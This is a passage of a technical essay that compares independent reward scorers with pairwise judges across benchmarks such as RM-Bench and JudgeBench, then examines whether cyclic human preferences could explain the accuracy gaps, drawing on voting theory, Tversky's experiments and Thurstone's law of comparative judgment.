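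Some of these differences could be due to chance. The joint Qwen model's leads on the two best-of-four tests, which have 240 and 495 prompts, are each about two standard errors. Its 6.8-point lead on VideoRewardBench, which has 1,563 pairs, is nearly four standard errors. The published scores on MM-RLHF RewardBench are consistent with a test set of 170 pairs, so the separate scorer's 4.1-point lead there probably amounts to seven pairs.

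The training data may also differ. Yang and colleagues describe this comparison as using a 73,000-sample subset, but five of the joint Qwen model's six scores are identical to those in the paper's main results, where the joint Molmo model was trained on 436,000 samples. If the joint Qwen model was also trained on the larger set, part of its lead would come from the extra data.

### Splitting the gap between writing and reading

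The results of Song and colleagues make it possible to split the gap, because they include an independent scorer that writes a critique.

| Model, all from Qwen3-32B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression scorer | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Generative scorer (IRPM) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise generative judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

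Going from the Bradley-Terry scorer to the pairwise judge takes two steps. The model starts to write before it judges, and then it reads both responses:

$$\underbrace{77.7 - 71.6}_{6.1} = \underbrace{(77.1 - 71.6)}_{5.5\ \text{(writing)}} + \underbrace{(77.7 - 77.1)}_{0.6\ \text{(reading both)}}$$

About nine-tenths of the gap therefore appears in the first step, between two models that both read one response at a time, but the split varies by benchmark. On RM-Bench, the first step adds 5.3 points and the second adds 4.7, for a gap of 10.0 points. On JudgeBench, the first step adds 5.7 points and the second subtracts 3.5, for a gap of 2.2 points.

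The difference between two of these means has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the two results are treated as separate samples, nearly all of it from JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The 5.5-point step is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, while the 0.6-point step could easily be chance. The 3.5-point loss on JudgeBench is about 12 pairs, or one standard error. The 4.7-point gain on RM-Bench is about three standard errors even if only its 1,327 prompts count as independent.

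JudgeBench gives no credit when a judge contradicts itself across the two orders of a pair, which might also explain why Song and colleagues' judge scored below the generative scorer. If they used this rule and their judge contradicted itself on 10% of pairs, its accuracy averaged over the two orders would be 76.1% instead of 71.1%, ahead of the generative scorer.

A complete test would include a fourth model, a pairwise classifier that gives a verdict without writing. Song and colleagues don't report one, so it's unclear whether reading both responses would help a model more if it didn't write. They also cite two 70-billion-parameter models trained on the full HelpSteer3 data, a Bradley-Terry scorer at 73.7% and a generative judge at 78.9%. That 5.2-point gap is similar in size, but without an independent generative scorer, we can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading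 both responses.

### What written reasoning contributes

Jian and colleagues also compared two kinds of independent scorer, Bradley-Terry scorers and PaTaRM, which writes an assessment before its score. They trained both on identical data from the same Qwen3 models.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 |
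| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 70.7 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

PaTaRM is 8.4 and 9.4 points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry scorers on RM-Bench, but 2.0 and 2.7 points less accurate on RewardBench. Its biggest advantage is on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style. The 8B Bradley-Terry scorer's accuracy drops 28.4 points from the easy pairs to the hard ones, compared with 8.1 points for PaTaRM. The Bradley-Terry scorers evidently rely more on length and formatting, which may help them on RewardBench, where different models often wrote the two responses.

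How the gap splits between writing and reading therefore depends on the benchmark. Song and colleagues averaged RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and writing clearly helps on at least RM-Bench. If they had used RewardBench, the writing step might have been negative, and the reading step would then have accounted for the whole gap.

Results from language models without reward training are further evidence that a Bradley-Terry scorer loses some of the language model's existing ability. Song and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen3-32B to reason and write a score, and it averaged 72.9% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 71.6% for the trained Bradley-Terry scorer. Jian and colleagues also found that untrained models did better on RM-Bench, scoring 71.0% and 73.2% compared with 70.3% and 70.9% for the Bradley-Terry scorers. All three differences are small. On RewardBench, however, the 8B Bradley-Terry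 scorer was 8.2 points better than the untrained model.

However, a generative scorer differs from a Bradley-Terry scorer in more than its written critique. It also keeps the language model's original output layer, learns by reinforcement learning, and scores each response several times during training. To isolate the effect of the critique, Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer to write only the score. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.8% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 66.4% on JudgeBench. The average drop of 2.4 points is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples.

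The score-only model still did better on RM-Bench than the 32-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry scorer (76.8% against 74.3%), so the visible critique can't be the only advantage of generative scorers. Reinforcement learning or the original output layer may matter. The score-only model may also have reasoned before answering, because Qwen3 models have a separate thinking mode. No ablation separates these explanations, so they are conjectures.

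### Coarse scores and ties

The pairwise judge's lead over a generative scorer depends partly on how ties are counted. Song and colleagues gave half credit for ties. Their 32-billion-parameter scorer tied on 5.1% of pairs in RM-Bench and 9.0% in JudgeBench, so counting ties as losses would lower its accuracy to 77.1% and 70.1%. Its mean across the two benchmarks would fall from 77.1% to 73.6%, and the judge's lead would grow from 0.6 to 4.1 points. If the scorer could instead break every tie, and was right as often on those pairs as on the rest, its mean would rise to 79.1%, 1.4 points ahead of the judge. The accuracy lost to coarse scores is probably smaller than this implies, because tied pairs are likely to be harder than average.

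Averaging several scores for each response breaks most ties. A tied pair already gets half credit, so breaking ties can raise accuracy by at most half the original tie rate. The last column of the table shows this limit.

| Benchmark | Ties, 1 sample | Ties, 8 samples | Accuracy, 1 sample | Accuracy, 2 samples | Accuracy, 8 samples | Gain, 8 samples | Most that ties could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
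| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 0.28% | 79.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 0.3% | 74.6 | 75.1 | 77.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| RewardBench | 5.0% | 0.13% | 87.3 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Preference Proxy, human votes | 11.3% | 0.89% | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Preference Proxy, correctness | 10.4% | 0.73% | 70.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

Song and colleagues call the high tie rate a key factor in why averaging works, but ties from coarse scores account for only part of the gain. On RM-Bench, RewardBench and the correctness pairs, averaging improves accuracy by more than breaking every tie correctly could. The rest of the gain must come from pairs where noise in a single written score put the wrong response ahead and averaging corrected it.

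The human votes, by contrast, have the most ties but the smallest gain from averaging. If the whole 1.8-point gain came from ties, the averaged scores would have broken them correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Many of the tied pairs are probably close calls that another voter might have decided differently.

Coarse scores can't explain the gap between a pairwise judge and a Bradley-Terry scorer, because a Bradley-Terry scorer almost never ties.

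### The loss and the training data

The choice of loss affects an independent scorer's accuracy. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, where the data favoured Bradley-Terry training, the Bradley-Terry scorer beat the regression scorer by 3.6 points on RM-Bench and 1.8 on JudgeBench. The RM-Bench difference is more than three standard errors, and the JudgeBench difference amounts to about six pairs. A pairwise judge therefore looks better when compared with the regression scorer than with the Bradley-Terry scorer.

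The loss matters less among joint models. Yang and colleagues' Molmo model averaged 64.8% when trained with a loss that rewards only picking the best response, and 63.8% with the Plackett-Luce loss, which covers the whole ranking. Changing the small network that computes the scores moved the average by up to 4.3 points, about twice the gap on Qwen3-VL-4B.

Training data can affect accuracy as much as any of these factors. When Song and colleagues dropped pairs with only a slight preference, their 8-billion-parameter scorer improved from 70.7% to 72.9%, even though it had fewer training examples. Yang and colleagues' joint Molmo model rose from 64.8% to 71.2% when its training data grew from 73,000 to 436,000 samples. A comparison between models trained on different data could therefore show a gap of this size because of the data alone.

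More data may also help Bradley-Terry scorers in particular. Jian and colleagues argue that these scorers need a lot of it, because their own 8B scorer got 86.3% on RewardBench and Skywork's, trained on more data, got 92.5%. The evidence is weak, since the two scorers started from different language models and Jian and colleagues mark the Skywork result as possibly contaminated by test data. Still, independent scorers can score higher than the pairwise judges in the controlled comparisons, though this doesn't show that independent scoring is better. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 8.5 and 8.9 points above the 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge of Song and colleagues.

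### Model size and the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues trained their vector-based General Preference Model and a Bradley-Terry scorer on about 80,000 pairs and tested both on RewardBench. The difference between them shows how much a different kind of output can change the result, but it isn't an accuracy gap in the usual sense because neither model reads two responses together.

Besides the main model, they trained versions with vectors of two to eight numbers, with and without prompt-dependent weights and with and without scaling to length 1. That makes 16 versions for each language model.

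| Language model | Bradley-Terry scorer | Best vector model | Mean of 16 versions | Worst of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.9 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.6 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

With the 2-billion-parameter model, even the worst of the 16 vector versions beats the Bradley-Terry scorer by more than five points, so the choice of version doesn't explain the gain. A two-number vector without either addition scores 81.0%. But all 16 versions are compared with a single Bradley-Terry result, so if that scorer was badly trained, all 16 leads are too large. The Bradley-Terry scorer matches the vector models on safety and falls behind mainly on chat, where it scores 67.3% and they score 76.5% to 82.4%.

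With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best of the 16 versions is 1.3 points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry scorer. The average lead is about half a point, and three versions are less accurate than the scorer. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points if the results are treated as separate samples, so the lead is within sampling error. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best version by its score on the test itself, which tends to exaggerate its lead. On the reasoning pairs, the Bradley-Terry scorer is more accurate than all 16 versions.

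The fall from 7.4 to 1.3 points suggests that larger models benefit less, but the two language models also come from different families, and the larger one has less room to improve because it is already right on 90.6% of pairs. The vector model removed 30% of the small scorer's errors and 14% of the large scorer's, a smaller relative drop.

For models that read both responses, the accuracy gap shows no clear trend with model size. In Song and colleagues' results, the gap is 0.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.6 at 32 billion. In Jian and colleagues' results, it is 2.7 points at 8 billion and 2.5 at 14 billion. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

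### What seeing the other response adds

The cleanest test of the effect of reading both responses together is to run the same trained model on one response at a time and on both at once. Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM only to score single responses, then prompted it to choose the better of two shown together. The RewardBench results were as follows.

| RewardBench section | 8B, one at a time | 8B, both together | 14B, one at a time | 14B, both together |
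|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 87.7 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| Harder chat | 74.3 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 87.8 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 95.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 |

Each average gain is about 2.6 times its standard error. The weights didn't change, so differences in training data or loss can't explain the gains. The model wasn't trained to compare responses, so one that was might gain more.

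The largest gain at 8B is on reasoning, which includes pairs of programs where only one works. Seeing both programs may help the judge find the bug, because it can look for the place where they differ. This explanation also fits RM-Bench, where a correct answer and a wrong one may differ by a single word, and where the pairwise judge of Song and colleagues beat their generative scorer by 4.7 points. In the results that Jian and colleagues list, GPT-4o gets 74.5% of the reasoning pairs right when it scores responses separately and 88.1% when it compares them, though the 88.1% figure comes from another publication and may reflect a different prompt.

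Ties could also produce these gains, since a scorer might rate two programs equally if both look correct. If Jian and colleagues counted ties as losses, as RewardBench does, and PaTaRM tied as often as the scorer of Song and colleagues did on RewardBench (5.0%), half credit for ties would add 2.5 points to the accuracy of separate scoring and remove nearly all of the gap. A tie count for PaTaRM would show how much of its gain comes from spotting differences.

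Another possible benefit of the second response is that it gives the judge a reference point. Suppose response A deserves a 7 and response B deserves a 6, but the model is harsher in some runs than in others, so that each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An independent scorer judges A and B in separate runs, and the two errors don't cancel. If it averages $m$ runs for each response, the probability that A comes out ahead is

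$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the true difference, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the scorer is right 76% of the time with one run, 84% with two and 98% with eight. A pairwise judge reads both responses in one run, so a harsh run lowers its opinion of both and the comparison stays the same. In this example, it would always be right.

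If this explanation is correct, averaging should help independent scorers more than pairwise judges, and there is some evidence that it does. The scorer of Song and colleagues gained an average of 4.2 points on RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations from eight samples, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B gained 2.2 points from 32 samples. With eight samples, the scorer also reached 84.8% on RM-Bench, slightly above the 84.3% of the pairwise judge that had beaten it by 4.7 points. But Song and colleagues don't report averaged results for that judge, which might also have improved, and the DeepSeek model differs from their scorer in size and training data. The reference-point explanation is therefore still a conjecture. Testing it would require a scorer and a judge built from the same model and given the same number of samples.

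## What a gap can show about cycles in human preference

Written reasoning, coarse scores and random error all affect how well a model judges. A bolder explanation for pairwise models' higher accuracy is that human preferences don't fit on a single scale, so no independent scorer could reproduce them, however well it was trained.

If no set of scores fits people's preferences, a good pairwise model will beat every scorer. But a pairwise model can also beat a particular scorer when a perfect set of scores exists and that scorer hasn't learned it, so an accuracy gap alone isn't proof that the preferences contain cycles.

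### When one score per response is enough

Suppose many people judge every pair of responses in a fixed set for one prompt. Let $p(A, B)$ be the share of judgements that favour A over B. The best prediction for one more judgement is the response that the majority prefers. If the majority is 70%, this prediction is right 70% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice for every pair is the best possible pairwise rule unless the model knows something about the individual judge.

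Scoring each response separately can reproduce this rule if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example, the scores would need to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction.

Now suppose there is no cycle. A walk that starts at any response and keeps moving to one that a majority prefers to the current one can never revisit a response, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, the walk must end at one that no other response beats. That response gets the highest score and is set aside. The remaining responses also contain no cycle, so repeating the procedure finds the second-highest score, then the third, until none are left. If a majority prefers X to Y, Y can't be set aside while X remains, so X gets the higher score. For an exactly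 tied pair, either order gives the same accuracy.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* rules out three-way cycles in preferences. It holds if, whenever at least half of judgements favour A over B and at least half favour B over C, at least half also favour A over C. When no pair is exactly tied, checking every set of three is enough to rule out cycles of any length, because a longer cycle always contains a three-way one. Suppose a cycle runs from A to B to C to D and back to A. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle, and if a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C do.

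*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as the larger of those two. If 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then at least 70% must prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter and fixes the third percentage exactly, at 78% in this example.

Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that the Bradley-Terry model can never produce a cycle. They treat each judgement as a comparison of two values, each made up of an item's fixed quality and random noise, and the higher value wins. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, item A beats item B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher quality. The preferences therefore follow the order of the items' qualities, so they can't form a cycle.

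A scorer can therefore match the accuracy of the best pairwise rule under a much weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry. Even when people's preferences violate Bradley-Terry badly, a single scale may still predict their choices as accurately as that rule does.

### What a cycle costs

Suppose 80% of judgements favour A over B, 80% favour B over C, and 80% favour C over A. The table compares the best pairwise rule with scores that rank A first, B second and C third.

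| Pair | Majority preference | Accuracy of the pairwise rule | Accuracy of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B and C | B, 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C and A | C, 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | | 80% | 60% |

No other scores do better. Three of the six possible rankings of the three responses match two of the majorities and reach 60% accuracy, while the other three match only one and reach 40%. A trained Bradley-Terry scorer would give all three responses nearly the same score, so it might order them almost at random and average 50%.

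The same reasoning gives the loss for any set of responses. When a ranking goes against a majority of size $p$, accuracy on that pair falls from $p$ to $1-p$, a loss of $2p-1$. The best scores reverse the cheapest set of pairs that leaves no cycle:

$$\text{loss} = \min_{S} \sum_{(A,B) \in S} w_{AB}\,(2p_{AB} - 1)$$

Here $S$ is a set of pairs whose reversal removes every cycle, and $w_{AB}$ is the share of the test's judgements that concern A and B. In the example, one reversal is enough, and it lowers accuracy by a third of 60 points, or 20 points. With three responses, a researcher can try all six rankings. For large sets of responses, finding the reversals that lose the least accuracy is computationally hard.

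The best independent scores for a cycle of three responses reverse only its weakest majority, so a cycle produces a large accuracy gap only if all three majorities are strong. If the majorities are 90%, 80% and 55%, the pairwise rule is 75% accurate and the best scores are 71.7% accurate. If the weakest majority is 60%, the gap is 6.7 points. On a test with three responses per prompt, three-quarters of the prompts would need cycles of that strength to produce a 5-point gap.

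A small gap doesn't show that cycles are rare, though. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with invented results for five players and eight pairings. In six pairings, one player won 10 of 15 games, and in the other two, one player won 2 of 3. Any ranking that avoids reversing the 15-game pairings has to reverse both 3-game pairings. It gets a quarter of the pairings wrong, but its accuracy on individual games is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% when no pairing is reversed. The formula gives the same answer, since each reversed pairing has a weight of 3/96 and reversing it lowers accuracy on its games by 1/3, for a total loss of 2/96.

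The loss is larger if a test records only the majority's choice for each pair, because every pair then counts as unanimous. On the 80% cycle, the pairwise rule would be 100% accurate, and the best independent scores would be 66.7% accurate.

### Tests with one pair per prompt

Most reward model tests can't contain a cycle. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in at least three pairs, and many benchmarks have only one pair per prompt. Scoring every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 fits all the labels in these benchmarks, even if the labels are random.

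Tests with more responses per prompt often have no cycles in their labels either. RM-Bench has nine pairs per prompt, but each pair puts a correct response above an incorrect one, so scoring correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0 fits every label. JudgeBench also labels responses by correctness. Yang and colleagues built MR²Bench-Image by having people rank eight responses from best to worst, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. For its video counterpart, they removed the cycles before making the labels.

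Cyclic labels therefore can't be the immediate cause of the accuracy gaps on these tests. The Bradley-Terry scorer that Song and colleagues built on Qwen3-32B got 74.3% on RM-Bench, even though a perfect set of scores would get 100%. Cyclic labels aren't the immediate cause of the General Preference Model's lead on RewardBench either, because each pair in that test matches a better answer with a worse one.

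Cycles in human preference could still contribute to a gap on such a test. Suppose that answers to thousands of prompts come in three kinds, such as brief, friendly and thorough, and that people's preferences among the three form the 80% cycle. The test contains one randomly drawn pair per prompt. A pairwise model that has learned the cycle gets 80%. An independent model scores each response without the other one as input, so it gets at most 60% on average.

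However, someone who already had the labels could still assign scores that fit all of them. The same 20-point gap would appear if people's preferences were perfectly consistent and the scorer had learned them badly, so the test results can't distinguish the two cases.

Finding a cycle requires many judgements on each of the three pairs among the same three responses. To tell a 60% majority from an even split at two standard errors takes about 100 judgements per pair, and a 55% majority takes about 400. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five judgements per pair.

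### A fitted scorer can misorder consistent preferences

Even a test with all three pairs and reliable majorities can show a gap when there is no cycle. Suppose that 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. This could happen if B and C are the same serious answer, except that C contains an obvious mistake, and A is a humorous answer that about half of people prefer to either.

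The majorities put A first, B second and C third, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 match the best pairwise rule. But minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on equal numbers of the three comparisons gives B a score of 0.69, A 0 and C −0.78, which puts B above A.

| Comparison | Judgements | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 51% | 33% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 99% | 81% |

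The model ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A to B, because B beats C by a large margin. Once the scores are fitted, the model's predicted number of wins for each response matches the actual number. When every pair has the same number of judgements, a response with more wins therefore always gets a higher score. With 100 judgements per pair, B has 148 wins, A has 102 and C has 50.

This hardly affects accuracy on individual judgements, which is 66.3% for the fitted scores and 67.0% for the best scores. But if the test records only majority choices, the fitted scores get two of the three pairs right and a good pairwise model gets all three. The gap is then 33 points, as large as for a perfect three-way cycle, even though a single scale would fit these preferences exactly.

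The preferences in this example satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong version, which would require at least 99% to prefer A to C. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov split preferences into a part that comes from a ranking and a cyclic part. For three responses, the cyclic part is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, divided by three. It is always zero for an independent scorer. Here the log-odds are 0.04 for A over B, 4.60 for B over C and −0.04 for C over A, so the cyclic part is 1.53 for each of these comparisons.

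Preferences can have a large circular part without containing a cycle. In Singh and Davidov's three-item example, the ranking part separates neighbouring items by $\alpha$ and the circular part adds $\beta$ to each link. The preferences are strongly transitive if $\alpha$ is greater than $2\beta$, and they form a cycle only if $\alpha$ is less than $\beta/2$. In the wide range between these limits, the majority preferences form no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong. A pairwise model that predicts the probabilities better than a Bradley-Terry scorer may have learned only a circular part of this moderate size.

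The same reversal can occur in real data. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyses how 303 students in Vienna compared six universities as places to spend a semester abroad. The majority choices form a consistent order, from most to least preferred, of London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan and Stockholm. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, with 25 students expressing no preference.

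Cattelan fitted the Thurstone model, which works like Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. The fitted model ranks Barcelona above St. Gallen, with scores of 0.333 and 0.325, although St. Gallen won the direct vote between them by 10 votes. Barcelona did better against Milan and Stockholm, and if no preference counts as half a vote for each side, it has 708.5 votes in total against St. Gallen's 703. Both the 10-vote majority and the difference in scores could be due to chance, so this example only shows how a fit and a direct vote can disagree on a close pair.

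### An experiment with manufactured cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their General Preference Model, which represents each response as a vector, can learn cycles that a Bradley-Terry scorer can't. They built four small datasets of 216 to 363 items each from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness.

The preferences in each cycle come from different ratings. Response A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues recorded these as three preferences, and the model's input did not identify the rating behind each one. They then trained independent and pairwise reward models, using Gemma-2B-it as the base model.

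| Ratings that supply the links | Bradley-Terry scorer | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry scorer's performance to random guessing, which fits the third dataset. But even the best possible scores could get only two of every three links in the cycles right, or 66.7%, and the scorer came within about five points of that in the other three datasets.

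The experiment confirms that the vector model can represent cycles and that a scorer can't, but it is weak evidence that the vector model can predict them. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, then measured accuracy on different pairs from the same dataset. A model that has already seen the responses can learn where to place their vectors, and every group in the data is a cycle by construction. Testing prediction would require new prompts and a mixture of cyclic and consistent groups.

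The experiment also does not provide evidence that people have cyclic preferences. The ratings came from a language model, and each of the four ratings is consistent by itself. The cycle appears because the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. In the same way, Ann can be taller than Ben, Ben older than Carl, and Carl richer than Ann. An independent scorer given the name of the criterion along with the response could fit every label.

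Zhang and colleagues also give two examples to show that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. In both, they suggest that some evaluators would prefer response A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but they report no counts of evaluators. The printed ratings don't support the cycles either. In the first example, a question about an arts centre in Mississippi, C has higher ratings than B on three of the four criteria, although the proposed cycle has B beating C. In the second, B has higher ratings than A on three of the four, although the cycle has A beating B.

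### Majority cycles among consistent people

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, described this problem in voting, and such cycles are now named after him. Suppose three readers rank three responses as follows.

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
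| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three readers, readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No single set of scores matches all three majority preferences, but a separate set of scores for each reader would match that reader's choices.

We can learn little about how a person judges from a cycle of this kind, but it means that a reward model needs more than one scale to serve these readers. A scorer with a separate scale for each reader would predict all nine judgements correctly if it were given the reader's identity. The best pairwise rule without that information would get 66.7%.

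A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so when everyone is consistent, the three majority percentages add up to at most 200%. The 80% cycle adds up to 240%, so at least some people would have to make choices that run in a circle. With consistent people, the weakest link is at most 66.7%, which limits the gap between the best pairwise rule and the best scores to 11.1 points for three responses.

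Cycles can arise even if people rate each response without considering the others. Makhijani and Ugander cite a set of four dice, known as Efron's dice, that beat one another in a circle. The faces can stand for readers' ratings:

- A gets a 4 from two-thirds of readers and a 0 from the rest.
- B gets a 3 from everyone.
- C gets a 6 from one-third of readers and a 2 from the rest.
- D gets a 5 from half of readers and a 1 from the other half.

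If a reader's rating of one response is unrelated to their ratings of the others, two-thirds of readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, two-thirds prefer C to D, and two-thirds prefer D to A. The proof that rules out cycles for Bradley-Terry requires the noise to have the same distribution for each response. That isn't true here, because some responses divide readers more than others.

### Cycles in one person's choices

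A single person's choices could form a cycle if the person prefers whichever item is better on more qualities. Makhijani and Ugander's model works roughly this way, with some random noise. Suppose a reader ranks three responses A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity, and C > A > B on tone. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. A reader who always chose the response that was better on more qualities would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 100% of the time.

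The best-known evidence that people do something similar is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people choices between gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, ignoring the small difference in probability, but to choose the better chance between the two extremes. Several participants chose in roughly this circular pattern. However, Tversky had selected his eight participants from a larger group because they had shown signs of it in an earlier session, so the result can't show how common such choices are.

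Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which reconsidered Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Their main objection is that a person who answers the same question many times may change their mind between answers. Someone who ranks A, B, C one day, B, C, A another and C, A, B a third will appear to have a cycle when a researcher adds up the answers, just as the three readers do. So a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is not enough to show that a person's preferences are cyclic at any one time.

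Regenwetter and colleagues instead asked whether the choices could come from some mixture of consistent rankings. For three options, such a mixture has to stay within the 200% limit. They found that data from many of the studies were compatible with consistent preferences.

In a later paper, Singh and Davidov still call intransitivity a recurring empirical phenomenon and cite four studies as reporting cyclic patterns. One of these, by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, is titled *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, so the cited literature is less one-sided than Singh and Davidov suggest.

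These experiments mostly use options that differ on one or two simple scales, and researchers often choose the options to produce cycles. Two chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, which gives a reader more qualities to trade off, but one answer could also be better on most of them.

### Cycles in judgements of model responses

The most relevant figures come from the data behind MR²Bench-Video. Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 human judgements of answers that 19 models gave to 497 questions about videos. They combined each question's judgements into a graph, with an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one. The graphs had 57,998 arrows in total, and 45,036 were left after a program removed arrows until no cycles remained.

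The program removed 12,962 arrows, or 22.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles to disagreement among annotators, so the large share removed need not mean that people's preferences are cyclic. The numbers are consistent with this explanation, since there were only about 1.6 judgements per arrow and most arrows therefore reflect the opinion of one or two people.

With few judgements per pair, cycles appear even when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C. If one person judges each pair, the three answers form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 25% if each answer were a coin toss. Even with majorities of 80%, 80% and 94%, the answers would form a cycle about 8% of the time.

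A rough calculation shows how much annotator disagreement would explain the removed arrows. Suppose each question has one true ranking, and a share $e$ of the arrows points the wrong way. Removing those arrows would remove every cycle, so the smallest share that must be removed is at most $e$. If $e$ were 22%, two annotators would agree on about 65% of pairs, which is within the 56% to 73% range measured on other datasets of text responses.

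The share of arrows removed could be lower or higher than the true error rate. Some wrong arrows never complete a cycle, so they would stay in the graph. But the program removed arrows greedily instead of searching for the smallest set to remove, so it may have deleted some unnecessarily. If the graph also kept an arrow in each direction when two annotators disagreed about a pair, those two arrows would form a cycle without a third answer, and the program would have to remove one.

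The removed arrows may include some real cycles, because ordinary mistakes, lasting differences in taste and circular preferences within one person would all have the same effect on the two totals. Duan and colleagues report cyclic relationships in many other datasets, including elections and online games, but the cause is uncertain there too. A game's rules can produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, regardless of anyone's preferences.

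Spreading the judgements widely gave Yang and colleagues the usable ranking they needed for each question. Detecting cycles with 55% majorities would take about 1,200 judgements for each group of three answers, so the same 94,000 judgements would cover only about 78 groups.

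## Whether people judge responses singly or by comparison

The judgements needed to find cycles are scarce, but psychologists have also studied how people make a single judgement. Most preference labels come from annotators who saw two responses together, and there are two accounts of how they compare them. On the *inner-value account*, each response has a value for the reader, who senses it with some error and compares two responses by subtracting one sensed value from the other. On the *comparison account*, comparing responses creates part of their value, so a response can be worth more beside one rival than beside another, or more beside a rival than alone. An independent scorer works as the inner-value account describes, while a pairwise model can fit either account.

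### An inner value, read with noise

The classic version of the inner-value account comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person who compares the same two specimens repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer, so Thurstone assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies. He defined his scale so that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution. The mean is the specimen's value, $S$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, is larger for a more ambiguous specimen. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

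The difference between two such impressions also has a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's law:

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

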